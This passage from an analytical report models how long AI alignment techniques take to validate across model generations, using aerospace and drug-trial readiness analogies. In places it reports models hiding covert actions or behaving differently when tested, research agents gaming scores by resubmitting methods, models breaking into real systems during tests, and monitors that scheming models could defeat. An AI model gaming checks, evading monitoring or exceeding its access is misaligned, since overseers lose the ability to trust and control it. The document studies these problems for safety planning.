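The formulas so far assume that a project that passes a gate never has to pass it again. This is reasonable for drugs, because the molecule in Phase III is the same one that passed Phase II. But AI developers keep replacing their models, and an alignment technique that worked on one model may fail on the next. *Stage regression* occurs when a technique returns to an earlier stage because the conditions under which researchers validated it no longer hold.

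### Reused hardware in spaceflight

Space engineers face the same problem when they want to reuse a *heritage* system, one that has already flown, in a new project. Under *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to NASA's systems engineering handbook, the system drops from TRL 9 to TRL 5, at least at first, if the design around it and the environment have changed. Further analysis may show that the new conditions are close enough to the old ones to justify TRL 6 or 7.

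The first launch of the European rocket Ariane 5, in June 1996, shows why the rule exists. Its navigation unit came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well, and ran nearly the same software. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the unit shut down when a number in the software grew too large for the space reserved for it. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had already failed in the same way, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after lift-off. Engineers had treated the unit as proven and hadn't tested it with Ariane 5's flight path.

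The Aerospace Corporation (2013), a non-profit that advises the US government on space programmes, warns about a less obvious version of this mistake. A project may decide early to reuse a part and never revisit the decision as its own design changes. It can then miss modifications the part needs, and the problem may appear only when engineers assemble the next larger unit, or in orbit. ECSS (2017), the body that writes Europe's space standards, also allows a project to rely on the maturity another project declared, as long as someone assesses the new conditions of use.

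Some changes to a technology don't lower its readiness level. Mankins's definitions, which appear in the National Research Council's *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program* (2008), count small fixes in roughly the first 30 days after launch as the last part of TRL 9, but planned upgrades don't inherit the system's level. AI developers need a similar distinction between a small update and a new *model generation*, a frontier model so different from the last that earlier safety evidence needs checking again.

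### The cost of starting again

Suppose validating a technique takes *T* months of work on one model generation, and the team must start over whenever a new generation arrives before the work is finished. New generations arrive at an average rate of *λ* per month, and the chance of an arrival in the next week doesn't depend on how long ago the last one came.

The chance that an attempt lasts *T* months without interruption is e^(−*λT*). The team therefore needs e^(*λT*) attempts on average, and all but the last of them fail. Each failed attempt ends with the arrival of one new generation. If *E* is the expected total time, an average of *λE* generations arrive during it, so

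*λE* = e^(*λT*) − 1, which gives *E* = (e^(*λT*) − 1) / *λ*

Computer scientists use the same model for jobs that have to start over after a failure, such as an interrupted file transfer. *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes this case from two milder ones, in which the job resumes where it stopped or the system abandons it for a different job.

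The table applies the formula assuming a new model generation arrives every four months. In the last column, only a quarter of generations invalidate the work, so an interruption comes every 16 months on average.

| Uninterrupted work needed | Expected time if every generation invalidates it | Expected time if a quarter do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 6 months | 14 months | 7.3 months |
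| 12 months | 76 months | 18 months |
| 18 months | 356 months | 33 months |

Work that takes less time than the typical gap between generations is delayed only a little, but the delay grows exponentially for work that takes longer. The 18 months in the last row is Wentworth's estimate for implementing, testing and deploying an idea. If every generation sent that work back to the start, it would take almost 30 years on average.

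Completion times also vary widely around the average. If the work takes 12 months and a new generation arrives every four months on average, the first attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, and the chance of finishing within two years is 20%. The median time is about 56 months, and almost one case in five takes more than ten years.

Uncertainty about the length of the work increases the expected total time. If a team thinks validation is equally likely to take six months or 18, the average length is 12 months. But the expected total time is 185 months, compared with 76 if validation always took 12, because the 18-month case accounts for most of the total. Asmussen and colleagues proved that if the length of a job has no upper limit, very long total times are much more common than in an exponential distribution, and the mean can even be infinite. This happens whenever the job lengths are lognormal,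 as transition times between readiness levels roughly are, and the interruptions are random. No real project takes infinitely long, because a team would abandon the technique or reduce the scope of its tests, but an average calculated from a typical length can be far too low.

A team may also need time to rebuild its tools before each new attempt. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013), a study of failures on large computers, gives a formula by Daly that includes a recovery time, *R*. If no intermediate results are saved, this recovery time multiplies the expected time by e^(*λR*). One month of rebuilding after each new generation would raise the expected time from 76 months to 98.

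The result also depends on how regularly the generations arrive. If one came exactly every four months, a team that needed three months would always finish on its first attempt, while a team that needed six would never finish. If arrivals are random, a gap is occasionally long enough for six months of work, but the team may still never finish if generations keep arriving faster. Asmussen, Ivanovs and Nielsen (2015) showed in *Time inhomogeneity in longest gap and longest run problems* that this can happen when the rate of interruptions grows faster than the logarithm of time, divided by the length of the job. The logarithm grows very slowly, so a rate that doubled every few years would eventually exceed this limit.

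### How often a new generation arrives

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

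In Epoch AI's table of release dates, sixteen models led in turn from the release of Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to that of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. They led for an average of 52 days each, with a standard deviation of 25 days. The changes of leader were more evenly spaced than random arrivals, which would have a standard deviation about as large as the average. No model led for as long as four months. If every change of leader had invalidated the work, a validation that needed four uninterrupted months would not have finished in those 27 months, although the formula gives an expected time of 16 months.

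However, a single developer's releases are more relevant than changes of leader, because the lead moves between companies and a new Google model doesn't change the Anthropic model on which a team has validated its technique. These releases are even more frequent than changes of leader. Epoch AI lists 13 Anthropic models released on 12 dates between 22 May 2025 and 24 July 2026, an average of one date every 39 days. Only one of the models, Claude Fable 5, took the lead.

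Most of these releases don't need to count as a new generation. Some are smaller models released after a more capable one, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Others are variants of an existing model, such as OpenAI's o3-pro, which spends longer on each question than o3. Two names can also refer to the same underlying model, as with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Successive versions can also be very close, as with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which scored 155.0 and 155.9 on the index, a difference well within the margin of error.

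One possible rule is to count a model as a new generation only when it scores at least five points above the last one counted. After Claude Opus 4 (143.0), the models that qualify are Opus 4.5 (150.0), Opus 4.6 (155.0) and Fable 5 (162.5). That is three generations in 14 months, or one every 4.7 months. The frontier of the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which would produce a five-point step about every four months. The table shows how much the choice of rule matters, assuming new generations arrive at random.

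| What counts as a new generation | Average interval | 3 months of work | 6 months of work | 12 months of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every Anthropic release date | 1.3 months | 12 months | 138 months | Over 1,000 years |
| Every change of leader on the index | 1.7 months | 8 months | 56 months | Over 100 years |
| An Anthropic model at least five points above the last one counted | 4.7 months | 4 months | 12 months | 56 months |

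The five-point threshold is arbitrary. If it were six points, only two Anthropic models would count, or one every seven months. The index is also an imperfect measure of whether earlier safety evidence still holds. A new training method could break a technique without raising the model's score, and familiar methods could raise the score by ten points while leaving the technique intact.

Anthropic's work on its classifiers shows that real teams don't start again at every release. Anthropic released new models in October 2024 and February 2025, during the nine months between the classifiers' first public test and their use in production. If each release had sent the team back to the start, it would have had to do all the work in the three months between the February release and the launch of Opus 4.

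### What carries over from one model to the next

How often a new model generation invalidates a technique depends on the technique. Anthropic's classifiers are separate from the main model, so they are relatively easy to move to a new one. A technique that relies on how the model responds is more likely to be invalidated.

*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gives an example with six AI agents that answer questions using a search tool. When the material contained no answer, every agent using an ordinary tool often made one up, and 65% of the invented answers copied text from an irrelevant passage. The researchers then had the tool refuse instead of returning irrelevant passages, and compared this with instructing the agents in the prompt.

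| Agents | Said they didn't know, ordinary tool | With an instruction in the prompt | With a refusal from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 (average) | 24.4% | 32.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 (average) | 1.4% | 17.3% | 3.2% |

The refusal worked far better than the instruction for the first three agents, cutting wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. For the two newer Claude models, it had almost no effect and the instruction worked better. A team that had chosen between the methods using Haiku 4.5 and the Qwen models would have picked the wrong one for Opus 5.5. The sixth agent, Search-R1, almost never admitted that it didn't know, and the researchers note that its training had never rewarded this.

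The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a new generation, because Haiku 4.5 is also smaller than Opus 5.5 and the Qwen models come from another company. But a developer who moves a technique from a small, cheap model to its newest large one also changes both size and generation.

Evidence that training works on new tasks does not show that it will work on new models. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI adapted deliberative alignment to reduce covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks its instructions or hides relevant information. They trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against such behaviour, then tested them in 26 evaluations that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. This is strong evidence that the training worked beyond its own examples, although some of the improvement came from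 the models' awareness of being tested.

But both models belonged to the same generation. A successor goes through its own training, so the developer has to repeat the anti-scheming training and test the result again. Further training can also teach a model to hide bad behaviour from monitoring instead of stopping it.

A technique can also stop being valid when the model stays the same but people use it differently. OpenAI's Boaz Barak writes on the blog Windows on Theory that alignment research has traditionally focused on how a model behaves in an isolated conversation. Developers now also need to align and monitor systems with vast numbers of agents. In NASA's terms, this is a change of environment, so evidence from isolated conversations would no longer support the highest readiness level.

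Interpretability tools are the most closely tied to a particular model, because they read its internal states. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break these states into parts called *features*, and researchers can graph how the features influence one another.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares autoencoders trained from different random starting points. Matching each feature in one autoencoder to a single feature in another reproduced only 22% of a graph, measured by its squared size. Matching each feature to a combination of up to 32 features raised the share to 57%. Refitting an autoencoder can therefore change the resulting explanation even when the model stays the same, so researchers may have to redo the analysis as well as the fitting.

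An autoencoder can remain usable after a mild change to the model. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied published autoencoders for two of Google's small Gemma models to *pruned* versions of those models, with some connections removed. It measured the share of variation in the models' internal states that the autoencoders failed to reproduce, so a lower share is better.

| Model | Unchanged | Wanda pruning | Pruning the smallest connections |
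|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, half of connections removed | 1.1% | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% of connections removed | 26.7% | 28.3% | 36.9% |

Wanda, a more careful pruning method, reduced the autoencoder's accuracy only slightly, while the simpler method of removing the smallest connections reduced it much more. Removing 50% of connections this way also cut the average number of active features in Gemma 3 from 11.4 to 4.5. A new generation is a bigger change than pruning, because the developer usually trains a different model instead of trimming an existing one. Similarly, activation probes like those Google uses in Gemini can't be expected to work on a model other than the one they were trained on.

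A new model can invalidate the test as well as the technique. In peralice's honeypot, telling the model it was in a benchmark made little difference to Fable 5.1 but a large difference to Fable 5.2. A developer who had shown the test was sound on Fable 5.1 would have been wrong to assume it was also sound on Fable 5.2.

### Ways to avoid starting over

The most obvious remedy is to shorten validation, for example by automating the tests. With a new generation every four months on average, cutting validation from 12 months to six reduces the expected time to finish from 76 months to 14, and cutting it to three reduces it to 4.5. Automation therefore shortens the expected time by much more than the working time it saves.

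The benefit shrinks if the same tools also speed up the development of new models. If validation takes half as long and new generations arrive twice as often, the expected time falls only from 76 months to 38. Some work is also hard to automate. Automated tests missed the universal jailbreak that a person later found for Anthropic's cheaper classifiers. A pilot needs weeks or months of real use, which faster computers don't shorten.

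Teams can also keep part of their work. *Workrs* (2023), which describes a system for distributing computing jobs, analyses a job that the computer divides into *N* parts, saving its progress after each one. A failure then costs only the current part. If saving takes no time, the expected total is

*E* = *N* × (e^(*λT*/*N*) − 1) / *λ*

Dividing 12 months of work into four parts reduces the expected time from 76 months to 18. Undivided work would also take an expected 18 months if only a quarter of generations invalidated it, because dividing the job by four has the same effect in the formula as dividing the rate of interruptions by four. If each save took a month, for example to document the results well enough for others to reuse, the expected time with four parts would be 25 months.

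For alignment, this only works if the saved parts remain valid when the model changes. Written rules, test scenarios and grading programs may remain valid, but results from the old model don't. If eight of the 12 months go into reusable preparation and four into tests on a particular model, the expected time is 8 months plus 6.9 for the interrupted part, or about 15 months. This estimate is optimistic because scenarios may need changes once a new model can recognise them as tests.

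Another option is to begin validation during training, before the model's release. Suppose generations arrive exactly every four months and testers get access to each one two months early. They then have six months with each model instead of four, enough for six months of validation. But the results arrive on the day the next model comes out, too late to protect most of the old model's users. The early versions also keep changing as training continues, so some tests will need repeating on the finished model.

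Developers could also release new generations less often. Releasing one every six months instead of every four would halve the expected time to finish 12 months of work, from 76 months to 38. A company that did this alone would probably lose its place to a competitor, because models lead the index only briefly. A developer can reduce this risk by continuing to release small updates and new variants, as long as they don't invalidate earlier evidence.

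Some techniques may not need to start validation again with each new model, because they improve as models become more capable. Barak writes that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow the developer's written specification. Deliberative alignment plausibly improves in this way, since a model that reasons better should also be better at applying rules. If so, a new generation needs a quick confirmation rather than a full validation.

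Barak doesn't think the improvement is enough to match the higher stakes of more capable models. He lists dishonesty, *reward hacking* (gaming the measure a model is supposed to satisfy) and vulnerability to attacks as unsolved problems. His assessment dates from early 2026 and covers models from his own employer, among others. GPT-6.1 Astra was a later exception to the trend.

He considers it especially good news that developers can use models to monitor other models, so supervision doesn't have to depend on people alone. He thinks this is possible because current models do little scheming or colluding. If later models did scheme, he expects that even measuring their alignment would be hard, because models already understand their own situation quite well. Monitoring by models would then fail with little warning, so developers need to recheck this assumption with each new generation, even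 if everything else carries over.

Developers could measure how often earlier evidence fails by running the same techniques and tests on every new model. The share of models on which a technique no longer passes would replace the one-quarter share assumed in the formula. With 12 months of work and a new model every four months, a share of 10% gives an expected time of 14 months, and 50% gives 28 months.

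## An illustrative estimate for alignment, and how far borrowed numbers can be trusted

The illustrative alignment scale has six stages and five gates. Nobody has measured how many techniques pass any of the gates, so running the pipeline model means assuming pass rates and stage times, then checking which assumptions change the answer most.

### Running the model once

If every gate passes the same share of techniques, a technique's chance of passing all five is that share raised to the fifth power. The portfolio formula then gives the number of independent attempts needed.

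| Pass rate at every gate | Chance of passing all five | Attempts for a 90% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 13 |
| 50% | 3% | 73 |
| 30% | 0.24% | 947 |

For comparison, a drug entering Phase I has a 6.7% chance of approval, the same chance that five equal gates would give if each passed 58%. Small errors in the pass rate compound over five gates, so if each gate passed 45% of techniques instead of 50%, the number of attempts needed would rise from 73 to 124.

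The next table gives assumed times, in months, for the first five stages. The middle column splits Wentworth's 18 months for implementing, testing and deploying an idea equally among stages 3, 4 and 5. The nine months for the first two stages are a guess.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High | Reason for the low and high figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposal | 1 | 3 | 12 | Low is a guess; high is the median step in NASA's data |
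| 2. Small models | 1 | 6 | 27 | Low assumes automated research; human feedback took 27 months from games to GPT-2 |
| 3. Large models | 2 | 6 | 12 | Low is a guess; human feedback took 12 months from GPT-2 to larger models |
| 4. Stress test | 2 | 6 | 12 | Testers attacked Anthropic's classifier prototype for two months; high is NASA's median step |
| 5. Pilot | 1 | 6 | 16 | Anthropic's later classifiers spent a month in shadow deployment; human feedback took 16 months from summaries to InstructGPT |
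| Total | 7 | 27 | 79 | |

The totals of 7 and 79 months are extremes, because few techniques would be fast or slow at every stage. Most attempts also end early. With the middle times and a 50% pass rate, an average attempt lasts 8.6 months. A team that tries one technique at a time, and starts another whenever one fails, would wait this many years on average for a success:

| Pass rate at every gate | Low times | Middle times | High times |
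|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.8 | 6.8 | 22 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 23 | 83 |
| 30% | 53 | 190 | 742 |

The wait depends most on the pass rate. Lowering the rate from 70% to 30% makes the wait 28 times longer at the middle stage times, while moving from the low to the high stage times makes it 12 to 14 times longer. Among the stage times, the early ones matter most to such a team because every attempt goes through them. Cutting two months from the proposal stage shortens the wait by 23%, compared with about 1% for the same cut to the pilot.

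If a planner can start all the attempts at once, the wait is the length of one successful path, which is 27 months at the middle times. The pass rate then only determines how many teams the planner needs. At 50% per gate, the planner needs 73 teams at the start, of which about 37 pass the first gate and about five reach the pilot.

### Whether alignment meets the conditions for borrowing

A planner could reasonably replace these guesses with measured rates and times from drug development or aerospace if alignment had a stable target, gates that measure the real outcome, many comparable past cases, independent projects and similar causes of delay.

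New models can undo earlier validation. If a new generation arrived every four months on average, and a quarter of generations sent the work in stages 3 to 5 back to the start, the whole path would take 42 months instead of 27.

Alignment gates also measure proxies, such as how often a model cheats in a prepared scenario. After several of its models broke into real systems during misconfigured tests, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment that severe. If only half of the techniques that pass all five gates work, a planner needs 147 attempts instead of 73 for a 90% chance of at least one that works. The planner also can't tell which of the techniques that passed work.

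Chancellor counted 10,954 drug programmes, but only five alignment techniques have both a starting date and a deployment date, and nobody has a list of the failures. If researchers saw three out of five techniques pass a gate, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Applying that range to all five gates gives an overall chance of success between less than 0.01% and 76%, which is too wide for planning.

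The assumption that attempts succeed or fail independently is weak even for drugs, and alignment techniques probably have more in common. Many rely on human or AI judgements of a model's answers, and most tests assume that the model isn't hiding its aims. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an assumption shared by all the techniques is false, in which case they all fail. If each attempt still has a 3% chance of success overall, 73 attempts give a 68% chance of at least one success, instead of 90% if they were independent.

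The causes of delay also differ, which probably makes the borrowed numbers too pessimistic. Drug trials take years because companies have to recruit and follow patients, and aerospace projects are slow because teams have to build hardware. A test on a small AI model can take less than an hour. Alignment techniques are held up by other things, such as the lack of access to an unreleased model or of a product to use them in. Aerospace technologies are also held up by the lack of a product, so NASA's late transitions may be a better guide than drug trials for alignment researchers outside AI companies.

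The structure of the calculation carries over best, along with warnings about long delays and missing failures. Better numbers have to come from alignment itself, and automated research has started to supply a few.

### Ten alignment failures and a team of AI agents

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix, one at a time, in small models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. The problems included deception, jailbreaks, reward hacking and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

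For each problem, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum and a leaderboard. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sent it to a separate program for scoring.

The score measured how far a method closed the gap between the original model and a perfect result on three to five public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. They rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The rules also banned training on benchmark data or on a stronger model's answers, and a monitoring agent checked the code.

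Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also held in nearly every comparison using Petri, a tool that plays out conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Optimising for a single benchmark didn't produce gains that carried over, which is a good reason for a gate to use several.

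In the same study, 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. This comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts per problem while the people got no second try. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also partly luck. Still, 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea did only about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction.

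Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to stage 3. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten problems together in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same Petri audit that was used to measure the 65%, while Anthropic's own training had to cover much more than these ten problems. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement survives extensive further training on other tasks.

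An earlier experiment did worse on a large model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine agents working on weak-to-strong training. On a measure where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weaker teacher and 1 is the best it could do, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more. When Anthropic applied the agents' best method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Anthropic tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method, so the result may be weak evidence about automated research in general, but it does show why a readiness scale needs a separate gate for large models.

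### Which stages AI shortens

Agents like these mainly speed up stages 1 and 2. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with minimal human help. If AI cut the first two stages from nine months to one, the middle path would take 19 months instead of 27. Even if the first three stages took no time, the stress test and pilot would still take 12 months.

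The saving in work could be much larger. At a 50% pass rate, 73 attempts take about 52 team-years, and 87% of that goes into the first three stages because only about nine techniques reach the stress test and five reach the pilot. The 947 attempts needed at a 30% pass rate also seem less far-fetched, since Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods.

But those 1,601 methods were far from independent. About 98% of the sycophancy methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of the power-seeking methods trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. If a shared approach is wrong, every method that uses it fails. A thousand similar attempts may be less useful than a few dozen that start from different ideas.

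The later gates are harder to speed up. AI can do part of the stress test, as OpenAI's auditing agents already do. But Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when agents work over several days, and that it may take many long runs to observe them reliably. A pilot also needs real users and calendar time. AI-enabled drug programmes show a similar pattern so far, with better results in Phase I but no clear gain in Phase II.

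Faster early stages could also make the later gates less reliable, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much a test result reveals about behaviour in real use, or combining evidence that shares assumptions. If ten papers each find a model safe but all rely on the same theory of how models behave, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent findings.

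Bowkis and colleagues argue that automation makes such errors harder to find. Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice, and agents built from the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Later results expose errors in most sciences, but in alignment the first sign of an error may be a misaligned model that is already in use.

Their argument is theoretical and mostly concerns AI far more capable than today's. Chen and colleagues accept much of it, which is partly why they chose problems with benchmarks fixed in advance. They still found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, usually an agent resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

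In the earlier example, the first gate passed 30% of the techniques that don't work. If automated research became so good at satisfying the tests that the gate passed 60% of these techniques, the next team would receive twice as many of them, and the share of passing techniques that work would fall from 25% to 14%. Anthropic similarly suggests that the main bottleneck could become evaluating ideas instead of producing them.

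### Correcting a borrowed rate with a few cases

A planner doesn't have to choose between a large but foreign dataset and a tiny one from alignment. Bayesian statistics combines them. The planner treats the borrowed rate as if it came from *w* earlier cases, where *w* reflects how relevant the other field seems, and adds the new cases:

new estimate = (*w* × borrowed rate + new passes) / (*w* + new cases)

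The nearest drug equivalent of the gate after the small-model stage is Phase II, the first real test of whether a drug works, and 28% of programmes pass it. If the planner gives this pass rate the same weight as ten alignment cases, it counts as 2.8 passes out of ten.

The human ideas in Chen and colleagues' study provide some new cases. There were 30 of them, covering seven problems. On four of the seven, at least one idea improved every benchmark without harming the model's capabilities. If the ideas were spread evenly and all had the same chance, each had about an 18% chance of doing this, which makes about five passes out of 30. The new estimate is

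(2.8 + 5) / (10 + 30) = 19.5%

With the other four gates at 50%, lowering this one from 28% to 19.5% raises the number of attempts needed for a 90% chance of success from 131 to 188. The estimate changes fairly little with *w*. It would be 17% with *w* = 2 and 25% with *w* = 100.

The choice of what to count matters more. The agents succeeded on all ten problems, so a planner who counted each search as one case would add ten passes out of ten and get 64%. But each search included about 150 attempts. Both figures come from the same study, and the difference is like that between counting drugs and counting drug–disease pairs. A planner who uses the 64% must also treat each attempt in the pipeline as a full search.

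The 19.5% figure is also flawed, because the number of people working on each problem varied and nobody could revise an idea after seeing it fail. Most techniques that reach deployment have gone through many revisions.

### Rival views of the method

Some researchers think alignment techniques develop mainly through revision, which a sequence of gates describes badly. Barak's belief in repeated experiments suggests a similar view. He wrote in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that safety would need several layers of defence, and that there would be no clear gap between the arrival of expert-level AI researchers and the deployment of powerful agents. He later added on Windows on Theory that AI can help with the experiments, but developers can't wait for it to solve the problem because they will keep deploying it where more is at stake.

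The scores in Chen and colleagues' study climbed steadily over a run, which supports his view. His view also changes the estimate a great deal. At a 50% pass rate and the middle times, a technique that repeats each failed stage with changes would get through all five gates in 4.5 years on average. Dropping each technique that fails and starting again with a new one would take 23 years.

That calculation is valid only if failures are visible. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback hides them, because it rewards a model for the mistakes that people overlook. A team that keeps revising until it sees no problems may be left with problems it can't see. Similarly, a useless technique with a 30% chance of passing a gate's test will pass after about three tries on average. *AGI Safety* adds that a model's abilities may cross a threshold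 suddenly, leaving no time for another round.

Others think the early stages are the main bottleneck because every current approach lacks something essential. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* describes "a common stumbling block for all approaches". Nate Soares expects a sudden jump in AI capabilities to break many existing alignment properties, and thinks current research neglects this problem. In the pipeline model this is a common-cause failure, meaning that one flaw makes all the approaches fail together. If there is a 70% chance that all current approaches lack the essential idea, even a thousand attempts at them can't raise the chance of success above 30%. The time needed to find a new idea is also the hardest number to borrow from another field. Terrain-relative navigation took 15 years to get from TRL 1 to 2.

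Evan Hubinger, who led the "sleeper agents" study, gives a reason to distrust today's pass rates, though he doesn't claim that a single idea is missing. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he argues that developers have so far met only the easy versions of the hard problems. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. He worries most about training models on long tasks in the real world, where gathering resources and power helps them succeed. If models become too sophisticated to check, developers will need a training method that works the first time. He suggests testing such methods on *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately misalign in ways they can measure.

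One reply is that this position is hard to test, since nobody can describe the missing idea well enough to check whether a technique contains it. Meanwhile, ordinary research keeps reducing measurable failures. The pipeline model is also still useful to someone who accepts the argument, because a new idea would have to go through the later stages. By Wentworth's figure, that would take about 18 months from the day someone had the idea. Hubinger supports using AI for alignment research but, like Barak, doesn't think people can leave the hard parts to it. He expects that people will still have to do much of the work when the hard problems arrive, and that there may not be enough time to do everything at the end.

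Another approach ignores stages and compares total effort. A 2026 LessWrong post estimates, with help from chatbots, that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years between about 1700 and 1900, and that rocketry took about 3.5 million up to the end of the Apollo programme. It puts AI safety work so far at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a central figure of 10,000. The post compares what each field had achieved after a similar amount of work and concludes that alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety, easier than Apollo, and about 10% done, or perhaps 20%. If effort keeps growing by 20% a year, finishing would take about 13 years if alignment is 10% done, or nine if it is 20% done.

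This method needs no pass rates and doesn't require anyone to decide where one technique ends and another begins. It also includes the effort spent on failures, which NASA's histories leave out. But the result depends almost entirely on the 10%, which the author calls a gut feeling. The two comparison fields also differ in size by a factor of more than 100, and because both succeeded, the comparison has its own survivor bias. Person-years will also become harder to compare if agents that cost about $4 an hour run most of the experiments.

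The 13 years and the 27 months measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The effort estimate is for making vastly superhuman AI safe, while the pipeline estimate is for getting one technique into routine use. Human feedback has been in routine use for years without solving the larger problem.
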